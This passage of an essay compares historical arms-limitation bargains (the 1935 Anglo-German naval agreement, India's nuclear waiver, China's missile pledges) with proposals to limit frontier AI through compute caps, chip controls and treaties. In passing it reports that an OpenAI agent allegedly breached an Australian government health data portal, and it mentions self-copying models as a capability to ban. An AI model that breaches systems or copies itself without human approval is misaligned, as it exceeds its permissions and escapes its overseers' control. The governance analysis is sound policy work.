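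The text of the agreement supported Britain's position. The best evidence for Germany's was the declaration that Hitler and Chamberlain, by then prime minister, signed after the Munich conference in September 1938. It called the naval agreement symbolic of the two peoples' desire never to go to war again. Chamberlain had included the agreement because Hitler had complained that its political basis would disappear if Britain meant to intervene in a European war. But a shared desire for peace fell well short of a promise to stay neutral whatever Germany did, and the declaration could not add a condition to notes signed three years earlier.

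Hitler may really have believed that Britain had given him a free hand in eastern Europe in exchange for the ratio. Chatfield, now minister for the coordination of defence, told the Cabinet on 3 May that Hitler had "persuaded himself" of this. Chamberlain said that Britain had never given such an undertaking, and that he had first learned of Hitler's belief when they met in September 1938. Chatfield later suggested that Britain might acknowledge the misunderstanding and accept that it would be better for the agreement to end, but the government defended the agreement as binding.

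The British guarantee to Poland cannot have been the original cause of the break, because Hitler had approved Plan Z two months earlier and had ordered the six battleships more than a year before that. The guarantee gave him an occasion to drop a limit that his building plans already contradicted, and to blame Britain for the break.

His promise to respect the size limits was no more reliable. Before the war began, German yards laid down two of the "H" battleships, although the navy had known since February 1938 that the design was well over 45,000 tons. Britain did not know this, but it was wary. In its reply, it cancelled its own forecasts of future strength and asked which cruiser limits Germany still accepted. It also asked how Germany would ensure that neither side could denounce a new agreement without the other's consent.

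The denunciation made no immediate difference at sea. Lord Stanhope, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Cabinet on 3 May that Germany was building as fast as it could but would not be able to exceed the 35 percent limit before 1942 or 1943. The political effect was larger. British ministers had treated the agreement as a measure of Hitler's attitude to Britain. Its end, followed by reports in June of faster German building, helped persuade them that they had to contain Germany with a group of allied states.

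### The fleet of September 1939

Britain declared war on 3 September 1939. The table compares the main German warships then in service with the totals in Plan Z, which included existing modern ships.

| Type | In service, September 1939 | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 2 modern, 2 old | 10 |
| Battlecruisers | 0 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 0 | 4 |
| Armoured ships | 3 | 15 |
| Heavy cruisers | 1 | 5 |
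| Light and scout cruisers | 6 | 35 |
| Destroyers | 21 | 68 |
| Submarines | 57 | 249 |

The five modern capital ships totalled 19 percent of the 525,000 tons on which Britain had based the ratio. The *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* were still unfinished, and Germany soon stopped work on the two "H" ships.

Germany was just as unprepared for a war on trade. Fewer than half of its submarines were large enough to operate in the Atlantic, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, thought he needed 300. He did not reach that number until 1943. Raeder wrote in 1940 that Hitler had hoped to delay the conflict with Britain until 1944 or 1945, when the navy would have had "a powerful U-boat superiority" and a better ratio in every other type of ship.

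## Later bargains with outsiders: India's nuclear trade and China's missile exports

Britain had little to offer Germany in 1935 except its consent, because Germany already had shipyards. In 2005 India wanted uranium and reactors that other countries had refused to sell it. China could build missiles without help, but in the 1990s it wanted relief from American sanctions. India and China were both outside the regimes concerned, and the United States worked out each bargain before the other members had a say.

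### Why India could not buy reactors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept "safeguards" on all their nuclear material, meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities and checks their records of the material. India never signed the treaty, and it tested nuclear explosives in 1974 and 1998.

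India's 1974 nuclear test prompted exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary body that coordinates its members' controls on civilian nuclear exports, as Kerr and Boese explain in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. The group decides by consensus. Since 1992 its guidelines have generally required any buyer other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those that use no imported goods. India could not meet this condition without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

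### The bargain of 2005 and 2006

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to change this. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to adjust international rules. Singh promised to separate India's civil and military nuclear facilities in phases and put the civil ones under safeguards. India would also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It would not sell the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to countries that lacked it. The Arms Control Association's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation* described the statement as a break with nearly three decades of American policy.

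India was already doing much of what it had promised the United States. In *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), the Indian Ministry of External Affairs counted the testing moratorium and new export controls among the commitments India had fulfilled. The document also set out the main new concession, the separation of facilities.

| Facilities | What India offered |
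|---|---|
| Thermal power reactors | Safeguards on 14 of 22 by 2014 |
| Two fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam | No safeguards |
| Future reactors | Safeguards on those that India classed as civilian |
| CIRUS research reactor | Permanent shutdown in 2010 |
| Three heavy water plants | Civilian status, but no safeguards |
| Tarapur reprocessing plant | Safeguards during particular runs, after 2010 |

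The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counted only eight of the 14 reactors as additions to those under safeguards. Inspectors already visited four of the others, and the two that Russia was building at Kudankulam were due for safeguards anyway. India said that the share of its thermal capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 percent, but the two large Russian reactors accounted for more than half of the extra capacity.

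The breeder reactors mattered more for weapons because they can produce more plutonium than they consume. India kept them out, saying the technology was still experimental. It could also exclude any facility within a larger military complex, even one that normally did no military work. India said openly that the two governments had not meant "to constrain India's strategic programme", its term for its nuclear weapons. The bargain did not limit the number of India's warheads or the plutonium and enriched uranium it could make for them.

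In return, the United States promised to help India get fuel from companies in several countries and to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption over its reactors' lifetime. If supplies still failed, the two governments would call together friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. These promises protected India's power stations but would also make cutting off fuel less effective as a punishment.

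### The suppliers' waiver

The United States could change its own law, but it needed the other suppliers' agreement to change the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. India negotiated a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, whose board approved it on 1 August 2008. Later that month the suppliers discussed an American draft for two days without reaching a decision, according to RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008) reports that New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, called the talks "robust and constructive" and expected a revised text.

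The Nuclear Suppliers Group met again in September. India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated his country's commitments on the second day, and the members adopted the waiver by consensus on 6 September. The *NSG Public Statement* (2008) lists China among the members. The peace organisation WILPF (2008) said that six governments had openly opposed the deal and that the United States had used strong-arm pressure on them.

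The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) allowed its members to sell India reactors, fuel and related technology for peaceful use in safeguarded civil facilities. Stricter rules still applied to the most sensitive exports, such as enrichment equipment. Members had to tell one another at each plenary meeting which transfers they had approved.

The waiver listed the testing moratorium among India's voluntary steps but did not directly mention future tests, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported. If a member thought circumstances required it, the group would meet and follow the consultation procedure in its guidelines. An Indian test would therefore lead to a discussion but would not automatically end the trade, much as the 1935 submarine clause had promised Britain only a "friendly discussion".

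India's safeguards agreement took effect on 11 May 2009. Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), India adds facilities to the inspection list "on the basis of its sole determination". India may also take "corrective measures", which the agreement does not define, to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies fail. India did carry out its schedule, and the IAEA recorded an addition to the list as late as March 2014.

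### Whether the deal rewarded India for staying outside

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Countries that joined the treaty had given up nuclear weapons partly to gain access to civil nuclear technology, and India now had that access while keeping its weapons. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) described the waiver as recognition of India's good record and the end of its isolation from the nuclear mainstream.

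Supporters of the deal replied that it brought eight more reactors under inspection, which was a real gain. But inspectors at a power station can only confirm that India is not diverting material from that station. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that some facilities are more dangerous than others, so a count of reactors is a poor measure of a separation plan. Imported fuel also left India free to use more of its own scarce uranium in the reactors that inspectors could not visit.

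In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* (2016), Robertson and Carlson found that India had not fully separated its civilian and military facilities. India had civilian sites without safeguards as well as safeguarded civilian sites and military ones, and material could move between these categories in ways outsiders could not follow. The safeguards agreement lets India, with the IAEA's consent, remove nuclear material from inspection if it substitutes an equivalent amount of the same element. Inspectors also cover some facilities only while safeguarded material is inside. Robertson and Carlson wanted India to give up the options that let it use safeguarded items to produce material outside safeguards.

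India would have had nuclear weapons with or without the deal. The ban had made its nuclear power programme smaller and more expensive, but India had still built and tested weapons. The suppliers gave up a rule that had failed to disarm India but still treated treaty members differently from everyone else. The harm from giving it up depended on whether other countries would seek the same treatment or take it without permission.

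### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan was the obvious candidate for a similar deal because, like India, it had nuclear weapons and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 2008, a month after the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India its waiver, China agreed to build two more power reactors at Chashma, in central Pakistan. The IAEA would inspect the new reactors, but the group's guidelines required safeguards on all of Pakistan's nuclear facilities, which Pakistan did not accept.

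Chinese reactor sales to Pakistan began long before the Indian precedent they appear to follow. According to Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, China started work on the first Chashma reactor in the 1990s. It signed the contract for the second on 5 May 2004, just before the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided to admit China. The group exempted that reactor because the contract predated China's membership.

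China's legal argument also did not involve India. In 2010 the American government held that China needed an exemption for the third and fourth reactors and decided to vote against one. China's foreign ministry answered that the reactors were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. If China had cited India's waiver as a precedent, it would have had to ask the group for its own, which any member could have blocked.

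The waiver for India probably weakened objections to China's reactor sales to Pakistan more than it encouraged the sales themselves. Robert Blake, an American assistant secretary of state, said in 2011 that the new reactors would be inconsistent with China's obligations, but he also supported Pakistan's efforts to meet its energy needs. His government had cited India's energy needs to justify the waiver. Kan found that American officials did not raise the dispute publicly at several high-level meetings with China. Similarly, France had planned the battleship *Richelieu* before the 1935 agreement, but the agreement made the ship easier to justify.

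China later completed both reactors and two larger ones at Karachi, and it began a fifth at Chashma at the end of 2024. India was still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2025. It had applied to join the group in 2016, but China opposed admitting a country that had not signed the treaty. American companies had not built a reactor in India since the waiver, partly because Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. In December 2025 India's parliament eased that law and opened nuclear power to private companies.

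### What China promised about missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which began in 1987, is an understanding among exporting countries rather than a treaty. Its members follow common guidelines and a common list of controlled goods, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and faces no penalty if the others disagree. The strictest rules cover "Category I" items, which include complete missiles able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, their major subsystems and the plants that make them. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such sales. "Category II" covers less sensitive parts and materials, which members consider case by case.

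Wolfsthal (1994) explains in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that the range figure was that of the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile, and the payload figure was the estimated minimum weight of a country's first nuclear warhead.

China, which had no part in drafting these rules, made a series of promises to the United States, usually in exchange for relief from sanctions that American law required. The table follows the account in the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements and Commitments* (2005).

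| Date | What China promised | What the United States did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1992 | To follow the regime's original guidelines | Ended sanctions on two Chinese companies | M-11 transfers to Pakistan and new sanctions in August 1993 |
| October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles in the 500 kg, 300 km class | Lifted the 1993 sanctions | Missile-related aid to Pakistan and Iran |
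| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish export controls | Waived sanctions for past transfers and resumed licensing for satellite launches | Further transfers and new sanctions in September 2001 |

The first dispute concerned the M-11, a short-range missile that China had built mainly for export. As with the *Deutschland*, whether it complied depended on how it was measured. It reportedly had a range of 280 kilometres with a payload of 800 kilograms, so China argued that it fell below the 300-kilometre limit. The United States replied that the missile would fly more than 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms.

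China accepted the American method in 1994. Under the U.S. State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), the ban covered any missile with the "inherent capability" to exceed both figures, whatever China advertised. On paper this was stricter than the rule for the regime's own members, who could still approve such exports on rare occasions. But Wolfsthal noted that Chinese officials never publicly conceded that the ban covered the M-11, and in 1996 China said its promises did not extend to the regime's list of parts and technology.

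The M-11 sales were also connected to a quarrel over Taiwan. In 1992 the United States decided to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which China regarded as breaking a promise the Americans had made in 1982. Chinese officials refused to discuss their dealings with Pakistan unless the United States reversed the decision. Wolfsthal thought that China might have sent the missiles to Pakistan in response, and he proposed that China and the United States restrict missile and aircraft sales together. Germany made a similar argument in April 1939, when it claimed that its naval limit depended on British policy elsewhere.

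### Disputed transfers and the failed application

The United States took eight years to decide that Pakistan had received complete M-11 missiles as well as parts. When it reached that finding in November 2000, it immediately waived the resulting sanctions on the Chinese suppliers but imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian recipients. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, explained that the law required a high standard of evidence. In the briefing printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), he said there would be no leakage if China applied its new rules.

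Within months the two governments were arguing again. A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan twelve shipments of missile components in early 2001, and the United States imposed sanctions on another company that September. China said it had fully carried out its policies, according to the Arms Control Association. Arms Control Today's *U.S., China Continue Missile Proliferation Talks* reported that part of the disagreement concerned contracts Chinese companies had signed before the 2000 pledge. China published its export regulations in August 2002, 21 months after promising them.

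The State Department described a cycle in which China denied a transfer or said its promises did not cover it, then made a new promise after long talks and received a sanctions waiver. The United States was itself a party to the dispute, and the department relied on intelligence that others could not examine. Still, the United States had waived sanctions several times, so it was not eager to punish China when the department found that Chinese suppliers had helped Pakistan's missile programme.

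The pledges may have had some effect on exports of complete missiles. *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (2024) reviews publicly known, reported and rumoured transfers from the 1980s to 2020, and finds that exports of entire ballistic missile systems were rare and mostly took place before 1994. Transfers of parts, materials and technical help continued. Fewer buyers could get whole missiles elsewhere than could get steel or electronics, and China's export controls had to cover many more companies to restrict parts and materials. Kan adds that Chinese help made recipients such as Pakistan better able to build their own missiles, so they needed fewer complete ones.

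China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. Weeks before the members met in Seoul that October, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one of them for missile sales. The members could not agree to admit China because of doubts about its export controls and conduct, an American official told Arms Control Today (*Missile Regime Puts Off China*, 2004). Russia and Britain were more willing the following year, according to the Arms Control Association, but the members did not take up the question. India joined in 2016. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, which the organisation stopped updating in April 2026, lists 35 members and describes China's application as still under review.

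Some Chinese scholars responded by calling for stronger export controls, partly to win international acceptance. Others came to see the regime as a Western club, and *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* links this cynicism to the failed application. It is hard to know whether membership would have changed China's behaviour. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China that same year, and China kept selling reactors to Pakistan.

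### The two cases and 1935

The three bargains differ most in how far the other members had a say and how far anyone could check the result.

| Question | Germany, 1935 | India, 2005 to 2008 | China, 1992 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the other members consent? | No; France objected | Yes, by consensus | The United States did not need their approval |
| What did the outsider do before it received the main benefit? | Signed the notes | Published a separation plan and negotiated safeguards | Gave promises |
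| Could anyone check compliance? | No right of inspection | Inspectors at listed facilities | No inspectors; American intelligence |

The consent each deal needed depended on what the outsider wanted. Hitler wanted British recognition, which Britain could give alone after giving France and Italy a few days' notice. India wanted to buy from all the suppliers, so each of them had a veto. In the Chinese case, the United States was mainly offering to lift its own sanctions. The Missile Technology Control Regime (1994) opened its annual meeting in Stockholm on the day of China's pledge that year, and its members simply noted the statement and hoped for a closer dialogue with China.

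The nuclear deal with India shows how little choice governments can have even when their consent is required. President Bush had committed the United States to the deal three years before the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided on it, so members that disliked it had to accept it or block a policy on which he had staked relations with India. They were better placed than France in June 1935, because they could delay the decision and negotiate over the text, but they did not get a clear rule on nuclear tests.

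India also had to do more in advance than Germany or China. By September 2008 it had named the reactors it would open to inspection and had an agreement with the IAEA, although the last reactors came under inspection only in 2014. The sequence agreed in 1994 favoured China, whose export ban would begin only after the United States had lifted sanctions. But sanctions relief is easier to reverse than recognition. The United States could sanction Chinese companies again in 2001, and suppliers could in principle stop selling fuel to India, but Britain could not restore the naval clauses of Versailles once it had accepted a German fleet.

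Inspection worked best where the promise concerned fixed sites. The IAEA can visit an Indian power reactor year after year, while a shipment of missile parts may leave no evidence that another government can make public. Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state, called China's 1994 ban "global and verifiable" (Scherr 1994, *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*), but the joint statement contained no means of verifying it.

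India's nuclear deal was no stricter than the 1935 Anglo-German agreement, despite its good inspections. The 1935 agreement limited the size of the German fleet, although Britain had no right to inspect the ships. India accepted inspectors at its civil reactors but no limit on its nuclear weapons.

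## New entrants to frontier AI, 2025 and 2026

In December 2026, no binding international agreement limited what frontier AI models could do. In July, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) had described efforts to reach one as still at a very early stage, and the arrangements that governments and companies made in the autumn did not limit capabilities either. Strictly speaking, newcomers to frontier AI are therefore not outsiders, because there is no limitation regime yet. In 1935, by contrast, Britain had to deal with Germany, which was outside naval limits that had already been negotiated. Governments can still decide how to treat AI newcomers before they write any limits.

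### The nearest arrangements

President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team and then an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board will oversee all three. The accord is voluntary, creates no legal duties and does not limit the size of the models a company can train. All six companies are American, so the accord does not cover any foreign developer.

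The US and Chinese governments have a separate arrangement. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. After Xi visited Washington in September, China's foreign ministry announced more talks in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported. In November Bessent said the two governments were setting up the channel and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

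Neither government has promised to build less. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Other countries are not part of the dialogue, although AI incidents can affect them too. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through a computer, breached one of the Australian government's health data portals.

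The European Union has binding rules in its AI Act. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU have the same duties as European ones. Crossing the threshold adds duties but does not prevent a developer from training larger models.

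### How far behind the newcomers are

The American developers' closest rivals are Chinese. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimated that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

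The gap between leading AI companies and new entrants can close suddenly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched recent American models such as OpenAI's o1, according to the legal research group LawAI. Until then, only four American companies had seemed to be at the frontier. Estimates of the gap also depend on which models outsiders can test. A comparison of public models could miss a system like Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from public release so that hackers could not exploit it.

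Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a newcomer can use one without having to build it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, according to Scher and colleagues, and had released many of them openly. Developers cannot recall these models now that others have copies. The naval treaties did not face this problem, because a navy could not copy a battleship and had to give up its own to supply one to another country.

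Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also entering frontier AI by investing in data centres. They have the money and energy to do this but depend on American chips. India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and several European countries have skilled researchers and could develop more advanced models if they had enough computing power.

### Bargains over chips

The United States has already tried to set limits country by country through its chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers. According to the Hudson Institute, the rule was meant to block Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and it capped shipments to some other countries. These included India, Israel, Poland and the three Baltic members of NATO. The caps were a kind of quantitative limit, although one government imposed them and they covered only what other countries could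 import. Critics in the chip industry and elsewhere called the rule unrealistic and unenforceable.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the administration to keep some system of tiers, treat India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips as leverage for deals with countries that lean towards neither the United States nor China.

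Deals with individual countries followed. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the US Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The Center for a New American Security had supported such partnerships in July, provided that safeguards kept the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute (CNAS 2025). Such safeguards would not stop a Gulf state from overtaking other countries, such as France or India.

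Access to American technology can attract governments that agree on little else. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

American policy towards China has been less consistent. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule also capped sales of such chips to China at half of sales to American customers. This cap is much like the ratio Britain accepted in 1935, since China's allowance rises with American purchases. But it covers only imports, and China also makes its own chips. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies should avoid helping China catch up, because their lead in compute lets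 them shape the rules for AI. As an American developer, Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals.

Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested to the news agency AFP that the two governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI dialogue. They may well get on better that way, but separate talks would leave the United States with less to trade for limits or inspections, because chips are probably the most valuable thing it can offer or withhold. Cocks made the same objection in 1935, when Britain settled the naval question apart from the security pacts.

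No body like the Nuclear Suppliers Group votes on these sales, so Washington can make each bargain without the formal consent of other suppliers. But it needs their cooperation to make a refusal effective. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines needed to produce them. If either company sold freely to a country that Washington had refused, the refusal would be much less effective.

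### What the proposals offer and threaten

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write such a treaty and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Later proposals include more detail on countries that refuse to join.

O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its democratic allies make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier developers, to share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to keep non-members from undercutting the other two. The benefits could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity for running them, or cash. Non-members would face controls on chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. A member that broke the rules could lose its access too.

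Scher and colleagues go much further. Under their draft, no party could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and training runs above 10²² would need approval. Parties would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in facilities open to inspectors. They could trade chips with each other under supervision, but would normally not sell them to non-parties. They would also use their intelligence services to monitor non-parties and could sanction them. As a last resort, a party could sabotage or destroy the hardware of any country it credibly believed was trying to build superintelligence.

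Finke is mainly concerned with how such an agreement would end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries accept a cap on training compute, while some states with a smaller capacity for frontier AI stay out. Those states could include Japan, South Korea, India, Israel and the Gulf states. The agreement would last five years while a new organisation worked out when members could safely relax the cap. A member could leave on four months' notice if, for example, an outsider was about to catch up.

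| Proposal | What members gain | What non-members face | How members check |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | A share in the benefits of AI | No access to the chips, cloud services and weights needed for high-risk models | Inspections, mutual reviews, intelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | Supervised use and trade of AI chips | No chips, surveillance, sanctions, force as a last resort | Chip registers, resident inspectors, short-notice inspections, intelligence |
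| Finke | Lower risk, and a right to leave | Pressure to sign | Left mostly to other proposals |

Other plans focus on preparation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes their claim that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" for this. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, in one jurisdiction or internationally, and suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good.

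In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Domestic measures like this can start quickly, but they would not slow a newcomer abroad.

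Countries that rank behind the United States and China have little power in most of these plans. IFP proposes that countries with national AI institutes cooperate on guidelines and ways to verify limits. O'Keefe wants the countries receiving benefits to take the lead in defining them. But in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the only initial members of the council that governs the agreement, and each has a veto. A French or Indian company that wanted to train even a medium-sized model would have to give the agreement's technical staff access to its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

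### Objections

A proposal that cuts off non-members only works if they cannot get chips elsewhere. O'Keefe points out that China is trying to build an independent chip industry and that his plan leaves open whether only democracies could join. He also warns that a country could accept shared chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Governments may also regulate their national champions leniently, or develop frontier AI themselves and resist regulating their own projects.

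Taiwan would be a problem for any treaty based on controlling chips, because it makes most of them but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The magazine Current Affairs made a broader objection to an earlier essay by Amodei, which proposed an "entente" of democracies. The magazine compared the entente to the alliances before the First World War and feared that dividing the world into two armed blocs would let a small incident grow into a general war. MIRI's draft avoids that division by having the United States and China lead together, but it makes every other country that wants advanced AI a possible target. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could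 also start a general war.

MIRI's plan also gives governments powers they could abuse, including surveillance of researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think uncontrolled development would concentrate power even more. They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was concerned enough in 2025 to accept a halt.

### Comparisons with the Washington treaty

Two of these works compare AI limits with the Washington treaty of 1922. Scher and colleagues cite it as a case of governments accepting limits below what they already had, since it required them to scrap capital ships. They also cite its inventories and notices of new ships as a model for registering chips. They add that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt such measures and doesn't show whether the measures will work.

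Finke thinks the treaty is relevant because it set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist. He says he would not recommend a right of withdrawal if no outsider could develop frontier AI, partly because of the treaty's "relative success". This is an odd lesson, because the treaty allowed withdrawal and Japan used that right. Finke dates Japan's notice to the end of a 24-year period, but it came less than thirteen years after the signing.

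The following comparison with the 1935 agreement is inferred from the naval record and goes beyond what either work argues. It covers what a limit on a newcomer would measure, how easily others could see the newcomer building, how quickly the newcomer could catch up, and who a separate deal would put at risk.

### What a ratio would measure

Negotiators could base a ratio on compute, spending or capability. Compute is the closest equivalent to tonnage. The Washington powers had to agree on "standard displacement" before they could compare ships. Scher and colleagues similarly convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" based on how many operations each chip performs per second.

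Tonnage was a much steadier measure of a ship's strength than training compute is of an AI model's capability. Better design got more from the same weight, as welding did in the *Deutschland*, but it did not make a 35,000-ton ship as strong as a 100,000-ton one. In AI, the operations needed to reach a given capability have fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, in three years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips.

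The same rate implies that a 35 percent limit would delay a newcomer by roughly a year. If a newcomer had 35 percent of the leader's training compute, the amount of compute stayed the same and new methods reached both sides, the newcomer could train a model equal to the leader's current best after about eleven and a half months. On the same assumptions, a lag of seven months corresponds to about 53 percent of the leader's compute.

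Spending would be a worse measure. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but a country without access to them would pay a different price for its own chips, and a government could easily hide electricity or staff costs in other budgets.

Governments actually worry about capability. Scher and colleagues would rather limit it directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Finke suggests banning specific abilities, such as a model copying itself without human help, though he accepts that developers might find ways around the tests. A ban of that kind would apply equally to everyone, since it is hard to see how a ratio like the naval agreement's 35 percent could apply to an ability.

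### A ratio that suits only the leader

The table shows a simple case with assumed numbers. A newcomer has 10 units of compute, and the leader agrees to let the newcomer build up to 35 percent of the leader's total. Later the leader doubles its compute to stay ahead of the second power.

| Country | Before the deal | Newcomer at its limit | After the leader doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 100 | 200 |
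| Second power | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Third power | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Newcomer | 10 | 35 | 70 |

The leader can be fairly satisfied with this deal. When the newcomer reaches its limit, the leader still has almost three times as much compute as the newcomer, and slightly more than the second power and the newcomer combined. After the leader doubles its compute, its lead over the newcomer grows from 65 units to 130.

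The third power starts with three times the newcomer's compute and ends with less than half as much as the newcomer. Although it is not a party to the deal, it would have to add 40 units to catch up. France was in a similar position with capital ships in 1935. The leader need not have intended this, because it expanded in response to the second power.

A fixed limit of 25 units would have kept the newcomer below the third power whatever the leader built. The newcomer might refuse it, but the leader would then know what it was asking the third power to give up in exchange for an agreement. The risk to the third power also depends on how the newcomer uses its compute. The third power has little to fear if the newcomer runs hospitals and translation services on its 35 units, but it would have more to fear from a large military programme.

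### How visible the building is

Large data centres are about as hard to hide as shipyards. A site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is conspicuous because of its size and electricity demand, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Better algorithms would make small sites matter more. If algorithms kept improving at the current rate, then three years from now a job that takes 16 H100s today would need less than one.

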